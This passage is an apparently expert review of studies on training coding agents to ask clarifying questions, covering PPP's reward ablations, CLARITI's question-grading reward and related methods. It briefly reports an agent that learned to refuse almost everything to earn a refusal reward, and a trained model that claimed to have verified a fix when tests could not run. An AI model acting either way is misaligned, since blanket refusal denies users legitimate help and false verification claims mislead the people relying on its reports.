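- Question quality gives +0.05 for a question that the user can easily answer and that addresses missing information, −0.1 for one that the user can't answer, and −0.5 for one that takes the user a lot of effort.
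- Preferences cost the agent points when it ignores them. Any question to the user who wants none costs 1 point, as much as a perfect task score earns, and a question without options costs 0.5 if the user wants multiple choice.

If the only risk is that the user can't answer, the bonus and the penalty cancel out when one question in three is unanswerable. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the user can answer more than two thirds of the time, before counting any benefit to the task. In the Wikipedia-search experiment, the agent got a small reward for every refusal and learned to refuse almost everything. PPP's bonus is harder to exploit this way because it depends on the question being useful.

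### What the agent learned

After training, the share of sessions in which the agent asked something rose from 50% to 100% on vague software tasks, and from 51% to 85% on tasks that involved answering difficult research questions by searching documents. The trained agent still seldom asked anything when requests were precise.

One of the test issues came from Astropy, an astronomy library, and concerned removing a column from a table of time series. The vague version included little beyond the error message, "expected 'time' as the first columns but found 'time'". The agent spent 14 turns exploring the code and trying unsuccessfully to reproduce the error, then asked which sequence of operations had triggered it. The simulated user explained that the error occurs after adding a second column to the list of required columns and then removing that column, and the agent fixed the bug.

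The agent looked for the answer before asking, as an agent in a real project should. But the overall jump from 50% to 100% is less impressive than it looks, because vague requests average 11 words and precise ones 194, so an agent could learn to ask whenever a request is short. Real issues often fall between those lengths, and a long issue can still lack one crucial detail. Removing only one or two details, as Pu and colleagues did in *LHAW*, would have made the test harder.

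The 100% also sits oddly with the user who wants no questions. Either the figure leaves that user out or the agent asked anyway.

The researchers trained further copies of the model with parts of the reward left out. These are the scores on vague software tasks, averaged over 20 user preferences, eight of which the agent hadn't met in training (one user wants every question in Italian, another wants a joke in it):

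| Reward during training | Task score | Question quality | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Task success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| Task success and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| Task success and question quality | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.83 | 36.60 | 12.96 |

The headline result is an average gain of 16.7 points over the untrained model, across these three scores and the same three on research tasks. Much of the gain comes from asking better questions and interacting better with the user. On the software task itself, the trained model matches GPT-5.

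The question-quality score also depends on which model plays the user. With other models in place of GPT-5-Nano, the same trained agent scored between 74.85 and 89.45. It scored highest with GPT-5, perhaps because GPT-5 understands the code better and can answer more.

### Does rewarding only task success suppress questions?

PPP concludes that optimising an agent only for its task harms its ability to interact with users, but its results support this for following preferences and hardly at all for asking questions. They therefore give little support to the suspicion that test-based rewards, which reward only task success, teach agents to guess instead of asking.

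With task success as the only reward, question quality fell from 43.70 to 42.45 on the 488 software tasks, a drop that could easily be chance. On the research tasks, the same score rose from 37.60 to 39.60. The researchers describe a notable decline during training, but little of it remained by the end. The preference score fell further, from 69 to 57 on software tasks. An agent that isn't rewarded for following a user's preferences, such as asking politely, briefly or in Italian, gradually follows them less, which is a different fault from guessing instead of asking.

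The quality score, however, measures whether a session demands little effort from the user (1) or not (0), rather than how many questions the agent asks. The untrained model asked nothing in half of its vague sessions, so it would have scored at least 50 if asking nothing always counted as low effort. It scored 43.70, so some sessions without questions presumably scored 0. An agent could therefore score about 43 by asking too little or by asking badly.

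The researchers' preliminary runs help to tell these apart, because they counted the questions per session:

| Reward for questions | Questions per session | Good questions per session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 |

With no reward or penalty for questions, the agent asked more than four times as many as it did with both, and about half were bad. In the main experiment, the copy trained without the question-quality reward also asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or found hard to answer. The researchers call this copy lazy because it relied on the user for information it could have looked up.

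This is what the arithmetic in the first section predicts when someone answers and questions aren't penalized. PPP is therefore evidence against the idea that test-based rewards inherently make agents guess. With a user present, agents asked too many questions, and the penalties were meant to reduce them. Most coding datasets have no user, so asking can't increase the reward.

How often the agent asks before training also matters. Seed-OSS-36B already asked in half of its vague sessions. If its eight attempts at a task were independent, more than 99% of groups would contain some attempts with a question and some without, so training could compare the two. If an agent never asked, the same reward could not reinforce asking.

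The question-quality reward did not improve task performance. The agent trained on task success alone scored 56.77, and the agent trained on the full reward scored 56.26. The extra reward did make the agent easier to work with, a benefit that task scores don't measure.

### The comparison nobody ran

PPP varied the reward but trained every model in the table on the same mixture of vague and precise requests, with the same simulated user. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of filtering out vague requests.

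A smaller comparison in the same study comes closer. The researchers trained the model under three conditions, which correspond to three of the four cells in the first section's table:

| Requests | User | Reward | Task score before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | None | Task success | 64.50 |
| Vague | None | Task success | 44.11 |
| Vague | Answers questions | All three parts | No better than without a user |

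Training helped most in the third condition, where a user was available. Before training, the model gained nothing from having the user, probably because it asked poor questions. This suggests that the ability to use answers isn't automatic but improves with training.

Compared with the second condition, though, the third both adds a user and changes the reward. In the first two conditions, the model had nobody to ask even during testing, so those runs measure how well it copes with a vague request on its own, not whether it would still ask if it could.

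The missing experiment is one that trains an agent only on clear requests, with a user who answers questions. It would be easy to run in UserVille. One copy of the model would train only on the full-text requests and another on the usual mixture, with the same user and reward, and both would then be tested on vague and precise requests. If the copy trained only on clear requests asked much less on the vague ones, filtering would be the cause. Under PPP's penalties it probably would ask less, because questions about a clear request could lose points but would rarely gain any, as with Qwen3-1.7B in the puzzle experiments.

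Even that experiment would need a careful definition of "clear". PPP treats the original GitHub issue as the precise request, but SWE-Gym came without clarity labels, and some of its original issues are surely vague. A simulated user who has read only the original issue can't supply what it left out, so on the vague issues the agent learns that asking doesn't help.

### From finding functions to fixing bugs

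Listing the right functions is an odd task for studying guessing, because the agent has to find where the problem is but never has to choose between two behaviours that the user might want. An agent could become very good at asking "What error do you see?" and still never ask whether a parameter should be made to work or be removed.

The researchers tested the trained model on complete repairs, using the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with vague requests. Training raised its success rate from 0.29 to about 0.36 and its questions per session from about 0.1 to 1.8, so the habit of asking carried over to a task it hadn't trained on. The extra seven successes in 100 are encouraging but could be partly luck. The untrained model solved 0.558 of the tasks when the requests were precise, so asking made up only about a quarter of the difference between vague and precise requests.

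On precise requests, the success rate slipped from 0.558 to around 0.530. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size. Taking both changes at face value, the trained model does better overall if more than about 29% of requests are as vague as the ones in the test:

0.07*v* > 0.028(1 − *v*), so *v* > 0.29.

Probably few real users write bug reports of only 11 words. If the reports left out less information, the gain would be smaller and the break-even share higher.

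In a user study, 33 participants worked with the PPP model, GPT-5 and Seed-OSS-36B without PPP training. They said the PPP model often asked clarifying questions and could follow restrictions such as a limit of two sentences. They also complained that it sometimes asked too many questions, repeated them or made them too general, and that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. It sometimes claimed to have verified a fix even though the tests couldn't run.

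Participants said the untrained model often jumped into coding too early. GPT-5 asked relevant questions in many cases and none in others, and sometimes also started before it understood the request. The study is small, but it is PPP's only evidence from real people, and the complaints about repeated questions don't show up in the simulated scores.

### CLARITI: which missing details matter

PPP rewards any question that addresses missing information, whatever the information is. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know first which missing details hurt most. (Vijayvargiya was also the first author of *Ambig-SWE*.)

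The researchers started with issues that SWE-bench Verified had left out as unclear. For 112 of these, the annotators' written explanations were detailed enough to identify what was missing. They sorted the missing information into six kinds, then checked 50 more issues and found no new kinds. The reasons for discarding issues were therefore a decent guide to what an agent should ask about.

To measure how important each kind of information is, they had GPT-5 rewrite the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, removing one to three kinds at random. For example, an Astropy developer had proposed adding a warning first and then, in version 5.2, ending the automatic wrapping of a certain type of column. In the rewritten issue, the developer only wonders whether the wrapping is still necessary. A reader could take that as a request to remove the wrapping, add a warning or start a discussion.

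Seed-OSS-36B then attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking questions and solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text. The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict success from which kinds of information were present, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind contributed.

An input's Shapley value is its average contribution across every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither an error message nor a suggested fix, 40% with only the error message, 30% with only the suggestion, and 44% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is 17. The suggestion adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The two values sum to 24 points, the total gain from having both inputs.

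In the actual ranking, error information came first, with a score of 0.183. Implementation details (how to make the fix) scored 0.098, expected behaviour 0.057 and external references 0.036. Software versions and steps to reproduce the problem fell in between. The scores are averages of absolute values, so they can be compared with one another but not read as percentage points.

There are several reasons to treat the ranking as provisional:

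- The confidence intervals of the categories overlap, as the researchers acknowledge.
- The statistical models predicted success with an accuracy above 0.80, which the researchers compare with a baseline of 0.52. But if 23.7% of attempts succeed, always predicting failure is right 76.3% of the time. Unless they balanced the sample first, knowing what was missing improved the prediction only slightly.
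- Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are bug fixes, for which an error message is naturally useful. Feature requests don't have one.

The paper also argues that the details users most often leave out aren't the ones that matter most. According to its text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the unclear issues and error information from 33%, but its table reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most common gap is also the most damaging, and the argument fails.

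Expected behaviour is the most interesting kind for the question of whether agents guess, because an agent makes it up when it picks an interpretation. Its score may be modest because agents can often work out the intended behaviour from the code, or because hidden tests seldom depend on it once the agent has found the bug, so the score doesn't mean that guessing about it is harmless.

### Training the questioner

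CLARITI is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. It reads an issue and writes all its questions at once, before the coding agent starts. GPT-5 plays the user and answers from the full issue, and the coding agent receives the issue and the answers. The coding agent is the same in every test, so any difference in results comes from the questions.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues first trained CLARITI to imitate good questions, using 3,000 issues paired with such questions, made from SWE-Gym's raw collection. After this training, the model asked about things the issue already stated and reused the same general questions for different issues. The researchers then tried to correct this with reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues.

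They didn't use the hidden tests as the reward, because each set of questions would have required a full repair attempt of up to 30 steps. A larger Qwen model instead grades the questions in four stages:

1. The share that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. The share that are specific, meaning not similar to each other or to questions about other issues.
3. The share that the full issue answers, which stands in for what a user would know.
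4. The average importance of the information they ask for, using weights from the Shapley ranking.

The final reward is the average of the four stage scores. Questions that score below one half in either of the first two stages score zero in the later stages. Suppose the model asks three new and distinct questions, about the error, the software version and the expected behaviour, and the user can answer two of them. The stage scores are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.72, so the reward is 0.85.

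Every stage of the reward is a share or an average. The reward therefore trains a model to ask good questions, but doesn't penalize asking too few. One answerable question about the error would score the maximum of 1, even if the issue lacked three other details.

The paper gives two lists of weights for the fourth stage. Only the list in the appendix reproduces the relevance score of 0.622 that the paper reports for CLARITI, so that is probably the one the researchers used. Here it is with the share of questions that each model asked about each kind of information:

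| Missing information | Weight | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 1.0 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.6 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version or environment | 0.59 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.58 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.42 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| External references | 0.23 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

In this list, expected behaviour has more than half the weight of error information, although its Shapley score is less than a third as high. The training mostly pushed CLARITI towards asking about errors. It asked 0.8 questions per issue about errors and 0.5 about expected behaviour, while GPT-5 asked 0.5 and 1.1 respectively.

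For example, the vague version of an issue from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, reports unexpected spaces in PDF output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit characters or "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting system that few people reporting such a problem could know. CLARITI asked for screenshots of correct and incorrect output, a small example and the software versions, and the user could answer all three requests.

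### What the questions achieved

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 vague versions of SWE-bench Verified issues:

| Who asked | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Of those, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 (22.4%) | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 74 (29.6%) | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 89 (35.6%) | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| CLARITI | 92 (36.8%) | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Nobody, full issue | 104 (41.6%) | – | – |

CLARITI gets about the same result as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, which is useful, but its lead of three tasks is too small to matter. The paper reports that CLARITI reaches 88% of the performance with the full issue. This measure makes every method look strong, because an agent that asks nothing already reaches 54%. CLARITI recovers 75% of the performance gap between the vague and the full issue, and GPT-5 recovers 69%.

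Nearly two thirds of CLARITI's questions still asked for information the user couldn't provide or had already provided. A real person might know more than the issue contains, so the true share could be lower, but they would have to read the questions either way.

CLARITI's three questions raised the success rate by 14.4 percentage points, or 4.8 points each, while GPT-5's raised it by 2.6 points each. With the penalty of 0.1 per question from the first section's example, neither model's questions would be worth asking. If a fix saves the user an hour and each question takes two minutes (both figures are invented), CLARITI's three questions take 6 minutes and save 8.6 on average, while GPT-5's five take about 10 and save 7.9. So asking the right questions can turn a loss into a gain, but only a small one, even when every issue is vague.

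Training by imitation alone barely helped. At that stage the model asked 1.5 questions per task and the agent solved 24.2% of tasks, compared with 22.4% with no questions. Other methods that teach by imitation, such as ClarifyCoder, may have the same limitation.

The success rate fell to 24.4% without the answerability stage and to 32.0% without the importance weights. The researchers infer that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context, but I'd be cautious about that inference.

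GPT-5 Nano's questions were unanswerable just as often, and the agent solved 29.6% of tasks with them. On 250 tasks, gaps of about five points can arise by chance.

A bigger gap is that all the training issues and all 250 test issues were vague, so the results don't measure how often CLARITI asks needless questions about clear issues. In one matplotlib task CLARITI asked nothing, while all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable and all of GPT-5 Nano's were redundant. The researchers think this restraint is a by-product of the reward. One example can't show that CLARITI would ask nothing when an issue is clear, and training only on vague issues gave it no incentive to learn to do so.

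CLARITI also asks its questions before anyone has looked at the code, so it can't tell when the project already answers them. The researchers found that it struggles to spot gaps that require a deep understanding of the code. By contrast, the PPP agent explored for 14 turns before it asked about the Astropy error. But early questions avoid the wasted work that Gulati and colleagues measured, so an agent that explores briefly and then asks would probably do better than either.

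### Other ways to reward a question

PPP and CLARITI both reward questions for their quality, and both had to use a language model to judge it. Results from training in other settings suggest how effective such rewards can be.

*SpeakRL* (2025) dropped task success from the reward and rewarded the model only for the timing and content of its questions, using 25,000 synthetic conversations. On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about bookings and similar services, the trained model succeeded 80% more often than its base model. Finding out what the customer wants is most of the job in those conversations but a small part of a code project, where a model trained this way would still have to write the fix.

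*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) keeps the reward for the final result and adds one for each question, based on how much information the answer contributes, to avoid rewarding useless questions. But an agent that never asks never receives the extra reward, so the reward can't teach it to start. A coding agent trained for a long time with nobody to answer its questions might have this problem, and would first need examples to imitate or an instruction to ask.

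Rewarding questions made no difference in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trained tool-using agents to help simulated users who leave things out. A bonus for repairing these gaps didn't change success on new tasks, because only 2 to 7% of the groups of attempts received a signal that differed from the ordinary task reward. On a benchmark where users withheld an identifier they would normally give, the trained agent already asked in 76% of cases, and 94% of those gaps closed. The missing identifiers explained only about one point of a 12.7-point loss, and the agent's main difficulty was keeping track of which requirements were still open.

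That finding comes from tool use and may not apply to code, but Peng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when their agents built whole projects from vague requests.

*CONTRA* involves no training. It checks the request and uses evidence from running code to find choices that would change the program's behaviour, then asks the user only about those. It improved the selection of questions across four coding agents, and its plugin for Claude Code lists the unresolved choices and their alternatives for a developer to review. A method like this can help an agent whatever its training data contained, so its success does not show whether that data caused the guessing.
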